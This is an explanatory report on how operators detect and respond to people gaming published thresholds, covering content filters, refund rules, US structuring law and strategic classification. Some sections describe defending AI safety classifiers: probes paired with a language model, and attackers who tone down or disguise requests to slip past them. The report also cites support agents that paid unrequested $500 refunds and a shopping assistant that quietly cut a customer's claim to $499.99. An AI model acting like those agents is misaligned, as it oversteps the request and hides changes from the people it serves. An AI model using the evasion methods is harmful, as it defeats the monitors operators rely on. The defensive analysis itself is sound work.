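An operator handling a million messages a day would have about 667 batches and two false alarms daily. A 5 per cent share of a batch is 75 messages. In a subset of the tests, the detector caught 74 per cent of batches with that share when they held 1,500 messages, but only 1 per cent when they held 100. An alarm identifies a batch, not a message or an account, so the operator still has to find the messages responsible.

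The trusted messages have to be free of attack messages. When Liu and colleagues made 5 per cent of them attack messages, the false-alarm rate rose to 63 per cent, and the detector missed nearly all batches in which 5 per cent of messages were attacks. Messages sent before anyone knew the threshold are therefore the safest choice, although ordinary use may have changed since then.

These figures are for attempts to copy a model, in which the queries cover many topics. Messages that probe a filter's threshold are much more alike, so searching for close matches would probably find them sooner than testing whole batches.

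### Scoring borderline messages with a second model

An operator can also score messages near the threshold with a second model, without disclosing that model or its scores. Someone who has learned to get a lower score from the first model will not necessarily get a low score from the second.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this arrangement on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their first model is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model answering the request, and so costs very little to run. The second is a full language model. The operator sets two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and treats each message according to the probe's score:

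- score ≤ τ₁: allow the message
- τ₁ < score < τ₂: let the language model decide
- score ≥ τ₂: flag the message

Sending about 8 per cent of messages to the language model gave a lower error rate than either model alone, though the margins of error were wide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second model, the combination cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every message.

The two models make different mistakes, as the table shows for some of the test sets.

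| Test messages | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Flagged wrongly | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Flagged wrongly | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain requests for attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack requests disguised by another model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for security testing, uses an invented example to show why a second model should make different mistakes from the first. In the example, 5 per cent of cases are real problems. The first model catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 30 per cent of harmless cases, so only 14 per cent of its alarms are correct. A second model then checks the alarms, confirming 85 per cent of the real problems and 10 per cent of the harmless cases. This raises the share of correct alarms to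 57 per cent, but only if the two models err independently. Two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same cases, so *Agentic Security* recommends using a second model from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule.

Having the second model check only the first model's alarms would not help against gaming, because a toned-down message has already passed the first model. It would also lower the share of real problems caught from 90 per cent to about 77. The second model has to check messages just below the threshold as well, and most of those are innocent. In the earlier example of 600 toned-down messages, 200 score between 0.7 and 0.8, along with about 8,000 ordinary messages. A second model with the error rates in the invented example would catch 170 of the 200 but wrongly flag 800 of the ordinary ones. If it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of ordinary messages,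 it would catch the same 170 with 80 false alarms.

Operators should therefore measure false alarms on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) did this for a production system in which a probe that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger group of classifiers, and recorded the refusal rate during the first week after deployment. When counting queries from people invited to attack the system, the paper included only users who had more than 5 per cent of their queries refused. An operator could use a similar threshold to choose which accounts to examine for repeated attempts, but would also need to set a minimum number of messages, because one refusal in fifteen exceeds 5 per cent.

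*MalProtect*, Liu and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues all report that attackers who adapt to defences of these kinds can weaken them.

The operator can also use the second model to measure gaming without blocking anything. In the earlier example, the bin from 0.75 to 0.80 holds 4,000 ordinary messages and 100 toned-down ones, too few to stand out in a histogram. Suppose the second model flagged 10 per cent of the messages in this bin before the threshold became known. At that rate it would now flag about 410 of the 4,100, but if it recognises 85 of the toned-down messages, it flags about 485. Chance typically moves that number by about 19, so the increase of 75 is clear evidence that the messages just below the threshold have changed. The operator has to use the same version of the second model for both periods.

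## Deciding what to do about an individual requester

An operator can be certain that some customers are gaming a threshold without knowing which ones. In the refund shop's corrected log, 1,320 claims lie between $475 and $500, while the fitted line predicts 1,020. The $500 rule therefore moved about 300 of them, or 23 per cent, into that range. If an employee picks one of these claims at random, there is a 77 per cent chance that the customer would have asked for the same amount without the rule.

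The true chance is slightly higher, because the shop excluded 150 claims from the corrected count to allow for prices that end in .99. With those claims included, 80 per cent of the claims in this range have nothing to do with the rule. The choice of curve makes little difference. Under the shop's earlier assumptions about how irregular the distribution could be, the rule moved between 20 and 26 per cent of the 1,320.

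### Adding a second signal

The employee needs a second fact about the claim. One candidate is that the amount matches no item or combination of items on the order. A customer who types in a lower figure creates this mismatch, but one who leaves an item off the form does not. Suppose half of the moved claims have the mismatch, and so do one in twenty of the others, because some honest customers ask for part of the price of a scratched table.

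| Claims between $475 and $500 | All | With a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Moved by the rule | 300 | 150 |
| Unaffected by the rule | 1,020 | 51 |
| Share moved by the rule | 23% | 75% |

The mismatch is ten times as common among moved claims as among the others. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in general form:

odds after the signal = odds before × (frequency of the signal under gaming ÷ frequency without gaming)

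The odds before are 300 to 1,020, or 0.29. Multiplying by ten gives 2.9, which is a probability of about 75 per cent.

The shop can estimate how often honest customers produce a mismatch by counting mismatches among claims well away from $500, where nobody has a reason to shade the amount. If 5 per cent of those claims have one, the shop should expect about 51 among the 1,020 ordinary claims near the threshold. Finding 201 means there are about 150 more than expected.

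A third signal of the same strength would raise the probability to 97 per cent, but only if it were independent of the second. An amount of exactly $499.99 is not independent of a mismatch, because both come from typing in a figure, so multiplying by ten for each would count one act twice. A delivery address that the customer shares with an account that has already split claims is closer to independent evidence.

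Repeated claims just below the threshold can also be innocent. Suppose one ordinary claim in 40 falls between $475 and $500. The chance that all three of a customer's claims fall in that range is one in 64,000, so a shop with 100,000 customers who each make three claims should expect one or two of them to do so by luck. A business that returns the same model of $480 printer every month will have every claim fall in that range.

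Even when the shop is 75 per cent sure that a customer lowered a claim to avoid review, the claim is probably honest. The shop estimated earlier that about 30 per cent of the moved claims were for undamaged goods, compared with 5 per cent of ordinary claims. If the mismatched claims are typical, about 48 of the 201, or 24 per cent, are false.

### The law against structuring

The United States has been judging individuals near a published threshold for about four decades. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to report large cash transactions, and the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Customers could avoid a report by splitting a deposit, which several federal appeals courts did not consider a crime. These rulings hampered cases against people who laundered drug money, according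 to *2033. Structuring*, an entry in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors.

Congress made structuring an offence in 1986. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) defines it to include cash transactions in any amount, at any number of banks and on any number of days, made to evade a report. A run of $9,500 deposits is therefore legal or illegal depending on why the customer made them.

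The courts soon had to decide how much a person must know to be guilty. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. An official explained that the casino had to report cash payments over $10,000. Ratzlaf then went to local banks in a limousine the casino provided, bought a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each, and used the cheques to pay the casino. The government did not claim the cash came from crime.

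Ratzlaf admitted knowing about the reports and wanting to avoid them, but denied knowing that this was illegal. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. At the time, the penalty applied only to "willful" violations, and the majority held that a violation was willful only if the defendant knew that structuring was unlawful.

Justice Ginsburg's opinion listed reasons for staying under $10,000 that are unrelated to laundering. A shopkeeper might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to lower the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The government's lawyers conceded that the shopkeeper could face prosecution under their reading of the law.

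The ruling forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. Congress removed the word "willfully" eight months later. Since then, as the U.S. Department of Justice explains, prosecutors have had to prove only that the person acted in order to evade the report.

A shop can avoid much of this argument by stating on its refund form that all claims on one order count towards a single total. Some honest customers would then stop splitting their claims, and those who continued could not say they didn't know the rule. In 1988 the Treasury similarly proposed that banks tell customers about the ban on structuring, but it withdrew the idea a year later.

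### An audit of seized bank accounts

The government can also take structured money through civil forfeiture, which does not require a conviction. It needs probable cause to seize the money, and to keep it, it must show that a violation was more likely than not. The shop's 75 per cent would meet the second standard, though one customer in four would be innocent.

*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this power. TIGTA identified 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized assets civilly, mainly for structuring, and drew a random sample of 306. Five did not belong in the sample, and the documents for 23 did not show where the money came from.

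In 252 of the remaining 278 cases, or 91 per cent, the auditors found no evidence of an illegal source or of any illegal activity besides the structuring. The IRS had established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

Because the cases were drawn at random, these figures fairly represent the seizures, but not everyone who stays under $10,000. Some of the 231 owners may also have hidden income that the IRS didn't discover. The IRS seldom referred the cases for a tax audit, and TIGTA thought many of the deposit patterns might indicate tax avoidance.

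TIGTA suggested that investigators pursued so much lawful money partly because some prosecutors promoted "quick hits", in which the government spotted a pattern, seized the funds, negotiated a settlement and moved on to the next case. The law allowed this because it did not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money.

The evidence for a seizure was mostly the pattern of transactions. Among 235 case files, 89 per cent listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86 per cent listed transactions on consecutive days. But 29 per cent also included some transactions over $10,000, which is unusual for someone trying to avoid reports. Investigators had considered interviewing the owner before the seizure in only six files.

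In 54 of 229 interviews, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that restricted how much cash the business could handle. Agents considered or checked 11 of these explanations and ignored 19, and the files for the other 24 don't show which happened. Insurance limits are difficult for any detector because they can produce a cluster at exactly the same amount as the threshold. A courier that insures parcels for up to $500 could produce the same kind of cluster in the refund shop's requests.

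In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances and with a senior official's approval. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015. Investigations with such seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they dropped to 22 in 2015. The IRS later sent about 1,861 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back.

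### The case for enforcement

Most of the owners had done what the government suspected. In 141 of the 229 interviews, or 62 per cent, the owner both knew that larger transactions required a form and admitted keeping them under $10,000 on purpose. (Agents advised owners of their right to silence in only five interviews, so some of the admissions may have come from people who did not know what was at stake.)

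The IRS rejected TIGTA's distinction between legal and illegal money, replying that a structuring case does not need an illegal source. There is a good argument for this position. A bank cannot tell whether a deposit comes from crime, and its report lets investigators find out. Someone who evades the report withholds the information that would have settled the question. If only proven criminals could be guilty of evasion, the government would have to solve the underlying crime before it could enforce the rule meant to help solve it.

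The same argument applies to refunds. A customer who splits a $900 claim keeps the employee from checking whether the camera is broken, and the shop can object to that without proving that the camera works. But this doesn't justify keeping the $900. The natural remedy is to carry out the review the customer avoided. Keeping the money treats the evasion as proof of what the review might have found, and the audit suggests how often that inference would be unsupported.

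### The 2025 guidance and the argument over $10,000

Banks must also report customers they suspect of structuring. FinCEN reported more than 500,000 such filings in 2023, according to GAO. Anthony (2026), of the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes the reporting system, told Congress that one of the most common reasons for filing a suspicious activity report is that a transaction was under $10,000.

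In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators told banks that a transaction at or near $10,000 is not by itself enough to require a suspicious activity report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed the transaction to avoid reporting. The guidance did not change the law, and banks may still use automated monitoring, but an alert is in effect only a reason to look further.

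The regulators added that a bank need not document a decision not to report. A refund shop would do better to keep a short note whenever it clears a customer, because otherwise the same printer returns could trigger the same inquiry every month.

The $10,000 threshold for currency reports in 1972 would have been about $72,880 in 2023, by GAO's calculation. As prices rise, more ordinary customers handle sums near the threshold, so being near it becomes weaker evidence against any one of them. GAO estimated that a $20,000 threshold would have cut the number of reports by 65 per cent. In 2023, law enforcement agencies opened fewer than 3 per cent of the reports from the previous ten years. Even so, an estimated 76 per cent of agencies thought a higher threshold would harm their work. Homeland Security investigators said it could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew the threshold.

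An October 2025 Senate bill would raise the figure to $30,000 and then adjust it for inflation, according to JD Supra's *The “Streamline Act” Seeks to Raise Reporting Thresholds*. In July 2026, lawmakers of both parties pressed FinCEN's director to act, Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. The director replied that senior Treasury officials were discussing the thresholds, although the agency's pending rule did not change them. By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering higher thresholds that would depend on how long a bank had known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

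Bessent's idea amounts to using a customer's history as evidence. A refund customer with thirty uneventful returns over five years is less likely to be gaming the rule than a new account with the same $490 claim, so the shop could start from a probability below 23 per cent. It should not start from zero, since fraudsters would then have a reason to take over old accounts.

### Agents that stop at their own limit

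Sometimes an amount lands on the threshold because the operator's own software put it there. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026), six language models played a customer support agent in a simulated company. A user demanded an immediate $1,200 refund for a business customer. The agent could pay at most $500 per refund, so it was supposed to pay nothing and pass the request to someone with more authority.

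The researchers work for Skilder, which sells access controls for agents. They ran each model ten times in each set-up. Under Skilder's enforced limit, no refund exceeded $500, but in 9 of the 60 trials the agent paid out $500 that nobody had requested. In another set-up, a coordinating agent handed the request to a support specialist whose limit the software did not enforce, and the specialist paid an unrequested $500 in 6 of 60 trials.

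The behaviour depended heavily on the model. Qwen 3.5 accounted for seven of the nine payments under the enforced limit and Ministral 3 for the other two. Claude Opus 4.7 made none of those nine but made four of the six in the other set-up. An operator therefore cannot predict its own rate from the pooled figures and has to test the model it uses.

These payments could make innocent customers look guilty. A histogram of refunds paid would show a spike at the limit, as if customers had worked out the largest amount they could get. If the customer then asked for the remaining $700, the agent might pay $500 and later $200, and the record would look like a clear case of splitting even though the customer had asked for the whole sum at the start.

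The shop can prevent this confusion by recording both the amount requested and the amount paid, and judging customers only by the amount requested. To stop the payments themselves, Stettler and colleagues suggest a rule that blocks a partial refund until the customer accepts it or a manager approves it.

A customer's shopping assistant that knows the $500 rule may cut a $530 claim to $499.99 without telling the customer. Purpose, which matters in structuring law, is then hard to establish, because the customer did not intend to avoid the rule and the assistant may have been trying to save time. The shop can show the customer the amount and ask for confirmation before it pays. If many of one assistant's claims have the same mismatch, the shop should raise it with the company that runs the assistant rather than restrict the customers, who did not choose the lower amounts.

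### A graded response

The shop has several responses available, and they differ mostly in how much they cost a customer who has done nothing wrong.

| Response | What the shop does | Evidence needed | Cost to an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Pays at once and notes the claim | A claim just below the threshold | None, if the note expires |
| Ask | Requests a photograph or a short explanation, then pays | One further signal, such as a mismatch | A few minutes |
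| Aggregate | Adds up related claims and applies the $500 rule to the total | A firm link, such as one order number | Loss of the fast lane for that order |
| Review | Sends the claim to the employee | A chance of a false claim high enough to cover the cost | A wait, and some risk of wrongful refusal |
| Restrict | Ends instant refunds for the account for a fixed time | A proven false claim, or repeated splitting after a warning | Slow refunds for months |

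A simple calculation shows why the evidence has to grow with the response. Let p be the probability that the customer's claim is false, G what the shop gains by acting against a false claim, H the harm of acting against an honest one, and C the cost of acting at all. Acting is worthwhile if

p × G > (1 − p) × H + C

which means that p must exceed (H + C) ÷ (G + H).

Suppose that asking for a photograph costs the shop $1, plus $5 in goodwill if the customer is honest, and saves $100 on average if the claim is false, because some fraudsters give up. The shop should ask whenever the chance that the claim is false exceeds about 6 per cent. If restricting an account saves $200 in later false claims when the customer is dishonest but loses $300 of trade when the customer is honest, the shop should restrict it only when that chance exceeds 60 per cent. A mismatched claim just under $500 has a 24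 per cent chance of being false, so the shop should ask for a photograph but not restrict the account. If it mistakenly used the 75 per cent chance of gaming instead, it would restrict the account.

Aggregation requires no judgement about the customer. Banks already add up a person's cash transactions over a business day and report any total above $10,000. TIGTA found that in 37 per cent of the case files it reviewed, banks had filed reports, usually without the customer's knowledge, on customers who had split a sum within one day. Splitting the sum did not avoid a report, and the bank did not have to decide why the customer had done it. The shop can treat two claims on one order the same way, with a polite message that the total needs review.

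The link has to be sound, though. Some police agencies told GAO that large reports combining unrelated people were no use to them. The refund shop would have the same problem with the parcel-forwarding warehouse.

When deciding whether to restrict a customer, the shop can look for the three things that prosecutors must prove, which are the act, knowledge of the rule and intent to evade it. A customer who splits an order once may never have read the form. If the shop explains the rule and the customer then splits another order across two accounts, the customer knew the rule, and the second account is good evidence of intent. Reporting a parcel missing when a signed delivery photograph shows otherwise is worse than gaming a threshold, and the shop can act on it whatever the amount.

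An operator might let an AI agent do some of these steps. Stettler and colleagues also tested whether agents gather evidence before they flag an account. A customer reported odd charges and an unfamiliar change of email address, and the agent was supposed to look up the customer and run a fraud check before deciding. The models did this properly in 53 to 60 of 60 trials, depending on the set-up. In the set-up with 53, all seven failures came from Ministral 3, which had only ten attempts. An operator should run such a test on the model it plans to use before letting it flag customers, and should probably let only a person restrict accounts.

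### What a review costs

Suppose a review costs the shop $25 in staff time and detects every false claim. If 5 per cent of claims are false, a review saves 5 per cent of the claim's value on average, so it saves more than it costs only for claims above $500. That could be why the shop chose the limit. A mismatched claim just under $500 has a 24 per cent chance of being false, so reviewing it saves about $115 on average, well above the $25 cost.

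About 11 per cent of all claims between $475 and $500 are false, so reviewing every one would also save more than it costs at first. But it would lower the threshold to $475, and customers would learn to claim just under that. The shop does better to choose which claims to review by signals other than the amount.

In Srivastava and Paul's benchmark of payment agents, one review cost 143 times the median payment, so reviewing a single median payment would lose money even if the operator were certain that it was improper. For payments this small, a review has to cover a whole account or session. At a 75 per cent chance of gaming, it would need to cover about 190 median payments to break even.

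False alarms raise the cost further. If the detectors are right about only one flagged session in 13, as estimated earlier, finding one real case takes 13 reviews, which together cost roughly as much as 1,860 median payments. Operators should let software ask the questions and add up the totals, and save human reviews for accounts whose combined payments are large.

Operators may also underestimate what a review costs. FinCEN's figures work out to about $3.40 per currency report, but several banks told GAO the true cost was between $10 and $81. They said the official figure left out manual checks, and one bank's representative put the branch manager's review alone at about 45 minutes. The shop should time a sample of its own reviews, including the messages to and from the customer, before deciding how many it can afford.

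### Letting the customer answer

The owners of the seized bank accounts could contest the seizure in court, but of the 252 whose money appeared lawful, only one got a ruling from a judge. She won because the government had missed a filing deadline. TIGTA concluded that the outcomes depended less on the facts than on how much risk and legal expense an owner would tolerate. In 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute if the owner settled.

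An appeal is therefore useful only if the time and effort it takes are worth much less to the customer than the amount at stake. For a $490 refund, the customer should be able to appeal by replying to a message and get an answer within a few days. The message should identify the claims and the rule the shop thinks they broke. A customer told only that the account "shows unusual activity" would not know to explain that two claims were for separate breakages a month apart.

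The shop should also ask a customer about their requests before restricting them. The IRS seized first because owners might otherwise have moved the money. A shop that has not yet paid a refund avoids this risk by holding that one payment while it waits for the reply. If the customer does not hear back by a stated deadline, the shop should pay.

Someone other than the employee who restricted the account should decide the appeal and record whether anyone checked the customer's explanation. When an explanation proves correct, the shop should look for other customers it applies to. If the courier's $500 insurance limit explains one claim, it probably explains many, and those customers should not have to appeal one by one.

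Similar cases should also have similar outcomes, which did not happen with the seizures. A car dealer who denied structuring and said that keeping deposits under $10,000 was routine business practice lost all of the roughly $262,000 the government had seized. In a case from the same IRS field office, a gun dealer got back $450,000 of $500,000, despite evidence of structuring $940,000 to avoid a tax audit. The shop can look for such disparities by having a second employee decide a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision.

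The shop can also check its probabilities against the number of successful appeals. If it restricts accounts only when it is 90 per cent sure, about 20 of every 200 restricted customers should be innocent. Some of them will not appeal. But if none of the 200 wins an appeal, the shop should find out whether its evidence is better than it thought or its appeals are not getting a fair hearing.

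## Whether to disclose, hide, randomise or redesign the threshold

Judging customers one at a time leaves the $500 rule in place, so customers still have a reason to game it. The shop can also change the rule, or change how much customers know about it. Most of the theory on these choices comes from strategic classification, which usually evaluates a rule against what each person would have requested without it. By that standard, the shop makes a mistake when a claim that would have been for $500 or more avoids review, or when a smaller claim goes to the employee. But the shop wants to catch false claims, and the amount is only a rough guide to those.

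### Publishing a stricter threshold

Hardt and colleagues propose publishing a threshold stricter than the one the operator wants. The operator collects a sample of requests for which it knows the right decision, and estimates how hard it is for requesters to change them. For each possible threshold, it predicts which requesters would change their requests to cross it, and counts the mistakes that would remain. It then publishes the threshold with the fewest mistakes.

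Suppose again that the shop would receive ten claims in each one-dollar range and that every customer values skipping review at $20. With a published limit of $500, about 200 customers with $500 to $520 of damage claim just under $500 and avoid review. If the shop publishes $480 instead, customers with $480 to $500 of damage claim $479.99 and get their money at once. Customers with $500 or more of damage would have to give up over $20, so they accept review. Practically every claim is then handled as the shop wanted.

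If the value of skipping review is spread evenly between $0 and $40, the best published limit is still $480, but about 50 claims of $500 or more skip review and about 50 smaller ones go to the employee. The total is about 100 mistakes instead of 200.

The method assumes that the operator knows the cost of changing a request and that this cost is separable, meaning it is the difference between the values of two states. Shading fits because the cost is the money the customer gives up. For arbitrary costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard to find, so no efficient method is known. A shop choosing among only a few hundred possible dollar limits could try them all. Its difficulty is learning the costs, although in the spam experiment by Hardt and colleagues, the method beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were wrong and only a little gaming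 occurred.

Lowering the limit by $20 won't stop the customers who worry the shop most. Someone with a false $900 claim will settle for $479.99 as readily as for $499.99, and a customer who splits an order can make the parts smaller.

The adjustment costs honest customers money. In the simple case, the 200 customers with $480 to $500 of damage used to receive full refunds and now lose $10 each on average, or $2,000 in total. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) use the term "social burden" for what people who deserve acceptance must spend to get it. They prove that whenever an institution gains from a more conservative rule, the social burden rises.

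Milli and colleagues also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. If two customers each have $490 of damage, the one who needs the money this week gives up $10.01 to get it in time, while the one with savings can claim the full amount and wait.

### Keeping the threshold secret

If no customer knew about the $500 limit, every claim would go where the shop intended and nobody would give up any money. Secrecy is therefore the best policy while it lasts. Hardt and colleagues consider it unreliable because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, retell a Bloomberg report about a lender that used data on applicants' phone use to approve loans. A fraudster studied its approvals for months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

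Partial secrecy can be worse than openness. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the prediction error of a hidden rule minus that of a published one, when the operator has designed both to withstand gaming. The paper gives a condition under which this price is positive, meaning that the operator makes fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

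The refund shop could run into this if it set the stricter $480 limit and kept it secret. The 200 customers with $480 to $500 of damage would not know to lower their claims, so all of them would go to review. An operator that adjusts its rule to account for gaming has to tell people the limit. An unadjusted $500 limit that stayed secret would not have this problem, so the result is not a general argument against secrecy.

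The case against hiding is stronger for an operator that keeps changing its rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* compares the worst-case number of mistakes when requesters see the current rule with the number when it is hidden and they respond to a weighted average of past rules. Hiding the rule can multiply the mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly requesters forget old rules. If each rule counts for 90 per cent as much as the one after it, γ is 0.9 and the factor is ten.

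In other cases the factor is the largest number of different original requests that could end up looking the same. If customers value skipping review at $20 and claim in whole dollars, about 20 original amounts could all become $499. Hiding the threshold also leads some people to change requests they would have left alone had they known that no worthwhile change would help. The operator then learns from a misleading record.

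These are worst-case results for operators that choose their rules without randomness while still learning which rule is best. The paper assumes that some rule would classify everyone correctly, and an operator that used it from the start would make no mistakes, whether or not it hid the rule. The result therefore matters little to a shop that has kept the same limit for years, and more to one that secretly resets its limit every month.

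Keeping the threshold secret also favours people with good sources of information. Bechavod and colleagues studied people who learn a hidden rule from the results of others like themselves, and found that unequal access to those results makes decisions unfair between groups, as summarised in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024). In the shop's case, readers of refund-fraud forums would know the limit, while most honest customers would not.

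### Duties to explain a decision

The law may limit how much an operator can hide. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating firm. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated their credit as too weak.

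The Court held that the customer could demand an easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

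The judgment did not require firms to publish exact thresholds. But when a rule depends on a single number, explaining what would have changed the result nearly reveals the threshold. If a customer learns that a $530 claim went to review but a $490 claim would not have, they know the threshold to within $40. When a score combines many features, a firm could explain which ones mattered without revealing the threshold.

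The right covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The shop's $500 limit probably falls outside it, because an employee decides refund claims of $500 or more and a few days' wait for a refund is probably not serious enough. An automatic refusal of credit is much more clearly covered, and an automatic suspension from a service that someone depends on for work might also qualify. The right protects only individuals, so a company whose purchasing agent hits a spending cap can't use it.

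### A range or a lottery

An operator can also disclose its threshold only partially. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* studies operators that do this, for instance by naming several possible rules, one of which is real. The shop could say only that its limit is between $480 and $520. A fixed limit would eventually become known, so the shop does better to draw a new one from that range for each order.

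If the threshold is drawn at random from a $40 range, lowering a claim by $1 within that range raises the chance of instant payment by 2.5 percentage points. A customer who values skipping review at $20 gains an average of 50 cents by doing this and gives up a dollar. Lowering the claim is worthwhile only for customers who value skipping review at more than $40, the width of the range. An operator can therefore stop most customers from lowering their claims by making the range wider than the value that ordinary customers put on skipping review.

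The table compares the options, assuming that this value varies evenly between $0 and $40 and that everyone knows a published rule.

| Rule | Claims of $500 or more that escape review | Claims under $500 sent to review | Money given up by customers with claims under $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published limit of $500 | 200 | 0 | $0 |
| Published limit of $480 | 50 | 50 | About $1,330 |
| Secret limit of $500, known to nobody | 0 | 0 | $0 |
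| Secret limit of $500, known to one in five | 40 | 0 | $0 |
| Secret limit of $480, known to nobody | 0 | 200 | $0 |
| Published lottery between $480 and $520 | 50 | 50 | $0 |

The lottery makes as many mistakes as the published $480 limit, but no customer gives up any money. Customers with false claims still have good reason to stay below $480, so those who still cluster there are more likely to be dishonest.

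Braverman and Garg analysed rules like this in a 2020 paper on randomness and noise in strategic classification. They showed that in many natural cases, the most efficient rule raises the chance of acceptance so gradually that nobody gains by changing a request. They also showed that once people stop gaming, the operator could classify more accurately with a sharp threshold. It is therefore tempted to drop the lottery, and people would then start gaming again. To prevent this, the shop would have to commit publicly to the lottery and keep to it.

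The shop should draw one random limit per order rather than per claim, or customers could withdraw a claim that went to review and file it again to get a new limit. A content filter should use the same randomly drawn threshold for near-identical messages, or writers could keep rewording a blocked message until it passed.

Björkegren and colleagues also point out that blurring a rule undermines a major purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how an operator will judge them.

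An operator can also draw a rule at random and tell the requester which rule was drawn before the requester acts. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study this version in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* because, in the worst case, it is better than revealing only the odds. The usual measure is regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule. Regret can grow in proportion to the number of requests if the operator reveals only the odds, but grows at most about as fast as the square root of that number if the operator reveals the draw.

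This is consistent with the lottery's good results in the table, which assumes that the shop knows how its claims and customers are distributed. Hutton and colleagues instead allow requests to arrive in the worst possible order while the operator is still learning which rule to use.

One of their algorithms could help the shop choose a limit. The shop occasionally announces that it will accept the next claim whatever it contains. That claimant has no reason to change anything, so the shop sees the original claim and can rule out every limit that would have handled it wrongly. For all other claims, the algorithm picks a limit at random from those not yet ruled out. With 100 possible limits and 1,000 claims, the shop would accept about 7 per cent of claims unconditionally.

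The algorithm assumes that one of the limits is perfect and that people alter requests but never invent them. A customer told that any claim will succeed might invent one for $800, so the shop would need to cap the offer and inspect the goods afterwards. Randomising also helps less as requests accumulate. After probably a few thousand in this example, no randomised method can guarantee much better results than a good method without randomness.

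### A field test in Kenya

Adjusting a threshold or choosing the width of a lottery requires knowing how strongly people will respond. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in the Kenyan experiment mentioned earlier, in which 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed an app designed to resemble those that lend money on the basis of phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid participants according to what it predicted about them.

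The app first rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour at a time, such as making calls, and the researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to fake. They estimated that a reward of one US cent per text would lead a typical participant to send about 29 extra texts a week, while the same reward per outgoing call would produce only about two extra calls.

The app then offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to participants it judged to have a particular trait, such as high income or intelligence. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two kinds of rule. The standard rule used the behaviours that best predicted the trait when nobody had a reason to fake them. The robust rule also took the estimated costs of faking into account. To identify high earners, for instance, the standard rule deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and the robust rule 0.11 cents,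 while both gave outgoing calls similar weight.

The researchers also randomised disclosure. Some participants learned only which trait the app was looking for, while others saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the traits.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
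| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing participants the formula increased the standard rule's error by 23 per cent. Replacing a hidden standard rule with a published robust one would increase the error by 9.3 per cent. Both figures are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The researchers' model of how participants respond, fitted to the first part of the experiment, gives a similar increase of 9.8 per cent, though they settled its final estimates only after the experiment had ended. When participants could see the formula, the robust rule was significantly more accurate than the standard rule across all traits, but the difference for income alone could easily have been due to chance.

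The experiment probably overstates how much worse disclosure is than everyday secrecy. Björkegren and colleagues kept the undisclosed formulas secret by never giving participants an undisclosed version of a challenge after they had seen the formula for the same trait. Real borrowers would have had months to experiment and share results. However, payments rose gradually with the app's prediction. A threshold would have rewarded people near it more sharply, so the results don't measure the harm from disclosing a cutoff. Phone use also predicted the traits poorly, explaining only about 3 per cent of the differences in income.

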